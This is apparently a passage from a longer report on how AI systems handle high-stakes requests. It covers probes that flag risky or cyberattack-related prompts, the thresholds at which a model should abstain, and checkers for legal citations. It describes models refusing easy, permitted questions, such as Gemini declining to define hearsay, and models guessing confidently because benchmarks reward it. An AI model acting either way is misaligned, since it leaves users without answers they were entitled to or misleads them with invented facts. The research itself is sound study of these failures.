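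Misjudged stakes are the least likely of these causes for lawyers, because every lawyer knows that a court filing matters. It is much harder to tell whether a particular lawyer trusted the tool too much or ran out of time. The explanation may differ in customer service. Nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the customer does, so the check a company can skip is testing before launch, and its managers may never have thought about the consequences of a wrong answer.

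Law firms could learn more from their own records, such as whether anyone opened a cited case before the document was filed. Courts need this kind of evidence too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that lawyers in New York must verify AI output in proportion to the task and the tool, but that the evidence they need to do this doesn't exist for generative AI. It finds enough evidence in only one area of legal technology, eDiscovery. Lawyers and computer scientists spent years together testing this software, which searches large collections of documents for a lawsuit.

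## Whether AI systems can recognise a high-stakes request

If software could identify high-stakes requests, people who don't have time to check every output could check the most important ones first. There are two main ways to automate this triage.

The first method is to show each request to a language model and ask it to rate the stakes. A deployer can do this with a written instruction, or can finetune the model, which means training it further on labeled examples. This method needs only the text of the request, but the deployer has to pay to run a second model on every request.

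The second approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The model computes these numbers anyway to answer, so a probe adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model would need the provider to run the probe.

### Building and testing a probe

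McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the two methods. They call an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's output could have substantial consequences in the real world. They built their probe in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of situations on the same theme. In one pair, a science class finds that a chemical plant is poisoning the sea, while another class is losing interest in composting.
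2. GPT-4o then wrote a message to fit each situation, varying the language, tone and length.
3. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7, those with uncertain ratings, and some that contained giveaway words such as "minor". About 8,000 were left.
4. The researchers ran these messages through Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, and trained the probe on the activations from layer 31 of its 80 layers.

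Their main probe computes two numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). One is a score, s, for how strongly the token suggests high stakes, and the other is a weight, w, for how much the token should count. The probe adds them up as

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights sum to 1, and converts z into a probability. In one message, the word "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the message low-stakes.

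McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probe on six sets of texts unlike the training messages: conversations with harmful requests, tasks in which an AI system uses software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labeled these texts too.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probe averaged about 0.92, roughly as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B did better when asked to rate the stakes, though the paper reports its score as 0.93 in one part and 0.97 in another. The probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 16,000 calculations per token compared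 with about 16 billion. This comparison assumes that the deployer is already using Llama-3.3-70B to answer the requests.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

The two methods can also be combined. McKenzie and colleagues had the probe score every text, sent those with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for these texts. For most of the language models they tried, this gave better results than either method alone with the same amount of computing. The combination came close to matching Llama-3.3-70B alone while using much less computing.

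Choosing cases near the median works when half of the texts are high-stakes, as in these tests. If only 1% are, almost all the texts near the median are low-stakes, and the doubtful cases have much higher scores. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this routing for real use, where the purpose of finding high-stakes requests is to examine them further.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used two fixed thresholds instead. Their probe at Google DeepMind detects requests that would help with cyberattacks, rather than high stakes in general. It clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of requests, yet the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. One version cost about a fiftieth as much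 as running the language model on every request.

The work informed Google's use of such probes in Gemini, so the two-stage design is practical. But Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and they developed new designs that work better on long inputs. A detector of stakes would face the same problem with long contracts and patient files.

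### Why most flags could be false alarms

An average AUROC above 0.9 is not enough to show that a detector is reliable when false alarms have to be rare. When McKenzie and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common high-stakes requests are. The table applies the probe's rates to a million requests.

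| | Half are high-stakes, as in the tests | 1% are high-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 215,000 | 4,300 |
| Missed | 285,000 | 5,700 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 30% |

Both columns use the same probe, but the second has 99 low-stakes requests for every high-stakes one, so even a small false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. The best language model would catch 5,500 of the 10,000 high-stakes requests, and about 36% of its flags would be right.

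Flags that are right 30% of the time can still be useful. In the earlier example, a $5 check pays for itself when a false citation would cost more than $278. If only 30% of the checks go to high-stakes requests and errors in the others cost almost nothing, the break-even loss rises to about $917, still far below the $10,000 at stake in the court brief. The 5,700 misses are a bigger problem, especially if employees assume that unflagged requests are safe.

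Lowering the threshold for flagging a request catches more of the high-stakes ones, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could work with a false alarm rate of 20% to 40%. If 1% of requests are high-stakes, a 20% rate would produce 198,000 false alarms per million requests. Even if the filter caught every high-stakes request, fewer than 5% of the requests it flagged would be high-stakes. Only an automatic second stage could check that many flagged requests.

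The 1% in this example is an assumption, but there is some evidence that high-stakes cases are rare in general traffic. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions that AI agents took through software tools. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversible actions are not always high-stakes, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be quite different in other work. A tool that only handles refunds or court papers would receive a larger share of high-stakes requests. If 10% were high-stakes, about 83% of the probe's flags would be right.

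### How far the test results carry over

Real requests are probably harder to classify than the test sets, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from those too. GPT-4o also wrote the training messages and labeled both the training and test texts, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than the actual stakes.

The paper's main contributors checked the labels by rating 20 texts from each test set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78%. The samples were small, but two people apparently disagreed on more than a fifth of the texts even after the ambiguous ones had been removed.

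The study also uses "high-stakes" both for requests where a correct answer is dangerous, such as help with money laundering, and for requests where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as a question about a drug dose. Checking facts helps only with the second kind. None of the six test sets focuses on court filings or refund rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about cases like *Mata* or Air Canada.

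Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It flagged a message from someone who had left by an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss a dangerous request combined with a harmless one, such as a request for a Barcelona travel plan followed by one for instructions on harassing people there. A customer who asks why they keep getting logged out, as Cursor's customers did, uses no alarming words, so a detector could easily miss the consequences of a wrong answer.

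Labeled examples from the deployer's own work make a probe much better at recognising high-stakes requests. In McKenzie and colleagues' summary of the research, adding 32 such examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than any language model they had prompted. Half of the examples were high-stakes, so a company where only 1% of requests are high-stakes would have to read about 12,800 random requests to find the 128 it needs for the larger set. Starting with complaints and refund disputes would be quicker, but these include only errors that somebody noticed.

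A deployer should run its own test even if it copies a published method. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using messages from the same synthetic collection. Their best probe scored 0.996 on similar messages but only 0.774 on the real conversations with harmful requests, where the 2025 probe on the 70B model had reached about 0.96.

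Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap comes from using a smaller model. That is probably only part of the reason, because McKenzie and colleagues also tested the 8B model and averaged 0.887 across all six sets. The newer study also used fewer training messages, a compressed version of the model and a different way of choosing the layer, any of which could have lowered the score.

### Ranking errors instead of rating them

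Rating the stakes of a single request from 1 to 10 is hard when the numbers have no fixed meaning. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models compare questions in *UtilityBench*, which arranges 15,000 questions from fields such as medicine, law and coding into 18,750 overlapping sets of four. In each set, the models picked the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, a method called best-worst scaling. At least two models judged each set, and others joined in when they disagreed.

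The researchers combined these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some sports rankings. It gives each question a score η (eta), chosen so that the chance of judging an error on question i worse than one on question j is

P(i worse than j) = e^ηᵢ / (e^ηᵢ + e^ηⱼ)

If the scores differ by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. Lei and colleagues then turned each score into a cost:

Lᵢ = 2 × e^(ηᵢ − median η)

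A wrong answer to the median question counts as a loss of 2, against a gain of 1 for a correct answer, and the losses range from 0.07 to about 105. The researchers chose 2 because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A company can therefore use the scale to rank errors and estimate roughly how many times worse one is than another, but it can't convert the scores to dollars.

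Twenty-five master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, so that their ranking could be compared with the models'. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The two rankings also tended to agree on questions from the same source, so the agreement didn't come only from putting medicine above algebra. This is good evidence that models and educated people rank the seriousness of errors similarly. It doesn't show that either ranking is right, because nobody compared the rankings with actual losses.

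Lei and colleagues told the model judges to assume that an ordinary adult relies on the wrong answer, but a deployer often doesn't know whether anyone will. The judges could also compare each question with three others, whereas a real request usually arrives alone. Asking models to consider the risk before answering had mixed effects on how they answered, which Lei and colleagues take as a sign that judging a single question remains hard. The models could also have judged the risk correctly but failed to act on it.

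A company could try to keep the benefits of comparison by ranking each new request against a fixed set of old ones. For example, employees who handle refunds could choose twenty past questions with known losses, and a model could rank each new question against those twenty.

### When the text doesn't show what the answer is for

A detector that receives only the text of a request has to give identical requests the same score, even when their stakes differ. Suppose two lawyers at the same firm type the same request for cases on whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a claim. One is collecting ideas for an internal note, where a false citation would cost $20, and the other is about to file a brief, where it would cost $10,000.

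If the text of citation requests never showed whether they were meant for filings, a detector that flagged 30% of the requests would flag 30% of those meant for filings and 30% of the others. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A better model might pick up subtler clues where there are any, but no model can identify a request's purpose from text that contains no clues to it.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe missed many high-stakes cases in the tool-use set because the stakes depended on where the system was running. A stock price is routine information in most conversations, but a wrong one can be expensive if a trading company's customers act on it immediately.

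Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its models ordered ever took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. On its 10-point risk scale, a group of actions described as autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, compared with 4.4 for retrieving and displaying patients' medical records. The trading score would be reasonable if the trades were simulated, but much too low if they involved large sums of real money.

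High-stakes requests are easier to recognise when the conversation shows why extra care is needed. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that spends longer reasoning. People in distress often write something that shows it, but a lawyer asking for a citation has no particular reason to mention that it is going into a brief.

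### Where the missing information could come from

A deployer often has information about the purpose of a request that the user never typed.

| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's standing instructions to the model | The tool drafts court papers or answers refund questions | The same instructions cover trivial and serious requests |
| The type of document | The text is going into a motion or a patient's record | People draft text in one place and paste it into another |
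| The recipient | The text is going to a court, a customer or a colleague | Often unknown until the text is finished |
| A question to the user | How the user plans to use the answer | Takes time, and the user may guess wrong |

Standing instructions are the easiest to add, because someone writes them once. They would help most with a tool that has a single purpose, such as an airline's refund chatbot. They would help less with a law firm's general assistant, since the same lawyer may use it for a note in the morning and a brief in the afternoon. The document type is more useful there. If the user is working in a template for court motions, the software can treat every citation in it as high-stakes without a detector.

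Asking the user whether a citation is for a court filing or an internal note may also cost less than it saves. Identifying the filing citations would save the law firm in the earlier example $175,000 a year. A question that takes ten seconds to answer costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour, or roughly $17,000 for all 100,000 citations. Even if users wrongly marked a quarter of the filing citations as notes, the firm's net saving would still be about $115,000. Asking once per document would cost less. But users who know that "court filing" leads to a slow check have a reason to choose "internal note".

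Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming tool, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped work by itself, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These figures concern uncertainty about the task and don't show whether a model would ask how someone plans to use an answer. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

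Sometimes even the user doesn't yet know whether a request is high-stakes, like the associate whose note ended up in a brief. The document type and recipient are therefore worth checking again when someone files or sends the text.

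## Whether AI systems answer more carefully when errors cost more

Recognising a high-stakes request helps only if the AI system then handles it more carefully. One way is abstention, declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A system should abstain often enough to avoid giving people false statements, but not so often that it is of little use.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Lei and colleagues assign a value to each outcome. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one scores −L, where L is the loss from that particular error. Refusing a question the system had enough information to answer scores −C, because the user still needs the answer and may have to call a support line to get it.

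Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth −C. Answering is at least as good when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

When C = 2 and the penalty for an error is L = 4, the system should answer only if p is at least 2/5, or 0.40. If the penalty rises to L = 50, p must be at least 48/51, or about 0.94. If L is no larger than C, the system should answer no matter how unsure it is.

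To follow the rule, a system needs good estimates of both p and L. Suppose its answer to the L = 50 question has an 80% chance of being right. Answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2, much worse than the −2 for refusing. A system that overestimates p at 95% will answer anyway, and so will one that gets p right but estimates L at only 4.

The rule also depends on whose losses count. In the earlier example of the refund chatbot, each wrong answer cost the company an average of $80, or $400 including customers' losses. If a correct answer saves $5 of staff time and refusing saves nothing, a company that counts only its own losses should let the chatbot answer when it is at least 94% sure (80/85). Including customers' losses raises the threshold to almost 99% (400/405).

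Some questions have no answer, like the Cursor user's question about a policy that didn't exist. Lei and colleagues give a system +1 for refusing these. If there is an even chance that a question has no answer, and L = 4 and C = 2, refusing scores −0.5 on average and answering scores at most −1.5. The system should therefore refuse, even if it is certain to answer correctly whenever an answer exists.

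### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of language models reward guessing, as exams do when students lose no marks for wrong answers. The tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing, even with a 1% chance of being right. Developers use these scores to compare models and training methods, which favors models that guess.

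Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains made-up facts.

Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if each error costs 1 |
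|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (21.8% against 20.2%). So its accuracy had been lower because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

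Test scoring explains why models keep guessing, but false statements begin earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word of its training text. The model can't use patterns to work out a fact it has seen only once. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. False references to publications are harder to explain this way, since most published works appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

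*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to OpenAI's version of this argument, objects that a model can only generate text, so it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. *Incentives or Ontology?* further claims that changing the rewards cannot fix the problem. Researchers can test that claim by training models with different rewards.

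A more serious gap is that Kalai and colleagues don't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing higher scores, though they do show that guessing raises scores.

### Telling a model what an error costs

The simplest remedy is to state the penalty for errors along with the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

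An earlier study, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), found almost no response to stated penalties for wrong answers. It tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages about −9 per question, while abstaining on every question would score zero.

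The later models may have been better at following such instructions, but the questions also differed. A model may detect a gap in its recall of an obscure date more easily than an error in its solution to a mathematics problem. These two studies can't show which explanation is correct.

### Twenty models with unstated costs

Users rarely tell a model how much harm an error would do, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. UtilityBench comes closer to normal use because the models have to judge the stakes themselves. Lei and colleagues ranked its 15,000 questions by the harm a wrong answer would do. Half of the questions are answerable, and the other half require a refusal, for example because information is missing, as when a question asks for the best treatment for a woman's hand tremors but gives no diagnosis.

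Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, six of which are shown here, and gave all of them a hint that they could refuse. The overall score, with C = 2, runs from 0 for the worst possible results to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
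| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

Four of these models got about 60% of the answerable questions right, but their overall scores range from 0.635 to 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, because it tried to answer many more unanswerable questions. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol for the woman with tremors, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer.

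A model can score well on high-stakes questions without becoming more careful as the stakes rise. Lei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol across subject areas where errors have consequences ranging from minor to serious. Each model seemed about equally willing to answer in every area. Gemini did better in the high-stakes areas because it was cautious everywhere, and half the test's questions call for a refusal, so caution raised its score.

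The main comparison used each model's lowest reasoning setting, so the models did little or no step-by-step work before answering. When Lei and colleagues raised the setting for four models, all four got more answerable questions right but also attempted more unanswerable ones. On GPT-5.6 Luna's highest setting, correct answers rose from 61% to 77% and proper refusals fell from 79% to 63%, for a small overall gain. MiMo V2.5 gained 13 points on answerable questions but lost 24 on unanswerable ones, and its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. The other two models' overall scores hardly changed.

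The wording of the instructions mattered more than reasoning. Under the plain hint, a model could answer only if it had enough information and was confident. Otherwise, it had to write "I cannot answer". Another instruction also allowed refusal, but required the model to assess the consequences of a wrong answer first.

| Model | No instruction | Plain hint | Assess the consequences first |
|---|---|---|---|
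| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The plain hint helped all four models. Asking about consequences helped more than the hint did only for DeepSeek, and it barely helped Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna compared with no instruction.

The 20 models don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon, which almost never invented a statute section in the Thai legal test. Those two may also be better at refusing when they should, but a model that reliably cites real statutes can still try to answer a question that has no answer.

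### When the right case is missing

In Demir's legal test, the six language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, often picked a wrong holding when the right one was not listed. Even the most cautious, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 38% of the time.

Demir also tried four decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, released in September 2026, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages where the right one was missing from the list. But it answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list. Each of the language models did so in fewer than 8%.

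Whether Jev's caution is worth having depends on what a wrong citation costs. Compared with Gemini, it made about 130 fewer wrong picks where the right holding was missing, and at least 660 more unneeded abstentions. On these figures, a lawyer should prefer Jev only if a wrong citation costs at least five times as much as an unneeded lookup. If a lookup takes ten minutes and costs $50, that is clearly true of a brief with $10,000 at stake and clearly false of an internal note with $20 at stake. (The comparison leaves out passages where a model picked a wrong holding although the right one was listed.)

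A firm can also use both kinds of model together. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half. A person reviewed the passages where the models disagreed, which adds to the cost.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn during training when to abstain. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it loses nothing by guessing. Mohamadi's team instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer, and trained separate copies of small models with different penalties for wrong answers.

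The first experiment used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

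A larger model showed the same trade-off on competition mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

In the first step, the model lost one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each error avoided. If refusing does no harm (C = 0), the more cautious copy is better only if the harm from an error is more than about 7 times the value of a correct answer. With C = 2, the harm has to be more than about 23 times that value.

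These results show that rewards can change whether a model guesses, at least for small models and questions with checkable answers. The trade-off also appeared on medical exam questions, including a set the model had not been trained on.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It became somewhat more cautious as the penalty rose, but did not match the copies trained for one penalty each. A law firm that uses AI for both internal notes and briefs might therefore need a separate copy for each, and a reliable way to tell the two kinds of request apart.

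### Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

A deployer can also leave the answering model alone and add a separate component that estimates p. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built one for Qwen3-14B, a model with downloadable weights:

1. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each, and software marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong.
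2. A second, specially trained version of the model learned to predict these marks from the question and answer alone.
3. The researchers used 500 other questions to adjust its predictions to match how often answers were actually right.
4. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance of its being right exceeded a set threshold, and otherwise abstained.

For comparison, Terven and colleagues asked the original model whether its own answer was true and adjusted its replies in the same way. With thresholds of 65% and 85%, this simpler method answered 20% of new trivia questions on average, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The trained component answered 31%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

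On questions from a different collection, however, the new system scored worse than a system that never answered. A company that tunes a confidence estimate on refund questions can't assume it will work on questions about baggage.

Asking a model to check its own answer can also fail when that answer is a common misconception, because the model will probably confirm it. In Phalod's *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), one small model's self-checks ranked a right answer above a wrong one 89% of the time on reasoning questions, but only 67% on questions about common misconceptions.

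Still, models often have useful information about their confidence that they don't act on. When Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence and ranked the answers by it, all five models' overall scores improved.

### What refusals cost

Caution can also make a system withhold answers it could easily have given. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to explain when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition. Lei and colleagues put the cost of an error on that question at 4.77, so with C = 2 the model needed to be only 48% sure to answer. It also refused to say what kind of drink a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade are, although the question described both as cocktails.

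In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested a set of prompts that make a model list the information it needs, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average reaches 90%. Across 11 models and 817 questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of questions. The models abstained on about 100 questions each, and Şenol counts 69% of these abstentions as lost value, apparently because the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Refusing questions that a model would get right 69% of the time is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error exceeds about 2.2 when C = 0, or 8.6 when C = 2.

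The right value of C depends on what other help people can get. When Lei and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 4, the ranking of the 20 models barely changed. The ranking changed a great deal at values of about 16 and above, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers more readily, rose. A company with a well-staffed support line should therefore prefer a cautious model, while one whose customers wait days for a reply may do better with a model that answers more readily.

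C, the harm from a refusal, may be highest for people who have nobody else to ask. Many of those who file fabricated citations have no lawyer, and a chatbot may be the only source of legal advice they can afford. If L, the harm from an error, is 50 and C is 20 for such a person, the required confidence is only 59%, compared with 94% when C = 2. But a person without a lawyer is also less likely to notice a wrong answer, which raises L. If L is 200, the required confidence rises to 90%. Having no alternative is therefore not enough reason to give someone a system that guesses more. Lei and colleagues chose their values of C and did not measure how much refusals harmed anyone, so the true value for these users could be quite different.

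A system can often give a qualified answer instead of a full answer or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring leaves out replies such as "I would guess...". A chatbot could explain to someone without a lawyer how appeal deadlines generally work, say that it isn't sure of the date in their case, and tell them to confirm it with the court clerk. This is more useful than refusing and less dangerous than inventing a date.

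### What model guidelines ask for

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, with some justification. In terms of the rule, it means only that L is larger than C, so a model might be expected to answer when it is 1% sure or only when it is 99% sure.

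UtilityBench doesn't always penalize a wrong answer more than an unneeded refusal. With C = 2, it penalizes the refusal more whenever L is below 2, as it is for half of the benchmark's questions. That seems reasonable for a practice algebra problem, where a mistake does little harm and a refusal gives the student nothing to work with.

The two companies' usage policies, with their rules on involving qualified professionals, don't say how sure the model itself should be before it answers.

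The UtilityBench results suggest that deployers should tell a model plainly, in its standing instructions, that it may refuse. Deployers who also want the model to weigh the consequences of an error should test that instruction first, because for two of the four models it removed nearly all the benefit of telling them they could refuse.

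## Checking claims and passing work to people

Besides answering or refusing, an AI system that is unsure of a statement can look up the source, mark the statement as unverified, ask what the text is for, or pass the matter to a person or a stronger model (deferral).

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A system could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the rule exists would not catch the mistake. Taranukhin and Shwartz want systems to narrow an answer to what the source supports, ask for missing facts, add a warning or correct a false assumption. In this case, the wrong answer would only make the user hurry. But a user who was told "60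 days" after losing to a private opponent could lose the right to appeal, so it is worth asking who the other side was.

### A brief with ten citations

Suppose a law firm's assistant has drafted a brief with ten citations. A full check could work like this:

1. The software lists each citation with its case name, volume and page, any quotation, and the claim it is meant to support. A citation that it overlooks here gets no check at all.
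2. It asks what the draft is for. The lawyer answers "court filing", so the software won't release the brief while any problem remains.
3. It looks up all ten citations. One is missing from the free database, and another belongs to a case with a different name.
4. It opens the other eight opinions and compares the quotations and page numbers. One quotation has a changed word.
5. It compares each claim with what the court decided. One opinion doesn't seem to support the claim.
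6. It refers the four doubtful citations to the lawyer, along with what it found.

| Citations | Result | What the lawyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Passed every check | Signs for them, and still answers for any error |
| 1 | Missing from the free database | Searches a paid one |
| 1 | Wrong case name | Corrects or removes it |
| 1 | Altered quotation | Restores the original words |
| 1 | Doubtful support | Reads the opinion |

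If the draft were an internal note, the software could skip steps 4 and 5 and release it with the two problem citations marked.

Checking a draft's claims depends on opening the sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) limited how many lines of a company's financial statement an AI reviewer could look up while checking AI-written drafts. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

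### What citation checkers catch

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI systems do such checks. They collected 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors. Of the texts, 1,000 came from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case had decided, and only 42 of them were right.

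The AI systems could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, with a limit of 30 steps per text. The table shows the share of errors that two of the systems caught in the 390 texts set aside for testing.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
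| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| *Share of flags that were right* | *40.8%* | *76.1%* |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are less impressive than they look, because Liu and colleagues made up citations to nonexistent series of law reports, whereas a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series.

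When a real case was cited for a point it doesn't support, GPT-5 missed the error about one time in six, and Claude Code missed it one time in three. Both might do worse on actual briefs. About 60% of these errors in the collection came from the AI-written statements, which often get the main point of a case wrong. A lawyer's draft may contain subtler errors, such as leaving out a condition the court attached to its ruling.

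Wrong page numbers often went undetected because free copies of opinions may not show the original pages. Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test texts that a CourtListener lookup could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. People without a lawyer, who file most of the fabricated citations, would have the most trouble disproving these false flags because they rarely have access to Westlaw.

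GPT-5 ran out of steps before reaching 37% of the errors it missed. This problem would be worse with full documents, because the texts typically contained only two citations each, while one brief the researchers collected had over 1,000.

Tests for scientific papers have similar gaps. *CiteAudit* (2026) checks whether a reference exists and whether its details are right. *RefVerifier* (2026) also checks whether the source supports the claim, but its test set has only eight manuscripts.

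Checkers are also poor at noticing what a text leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix it. A brief that leaves out an important contrary decision could therefore pass all the checks in the example.

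### When several models agree

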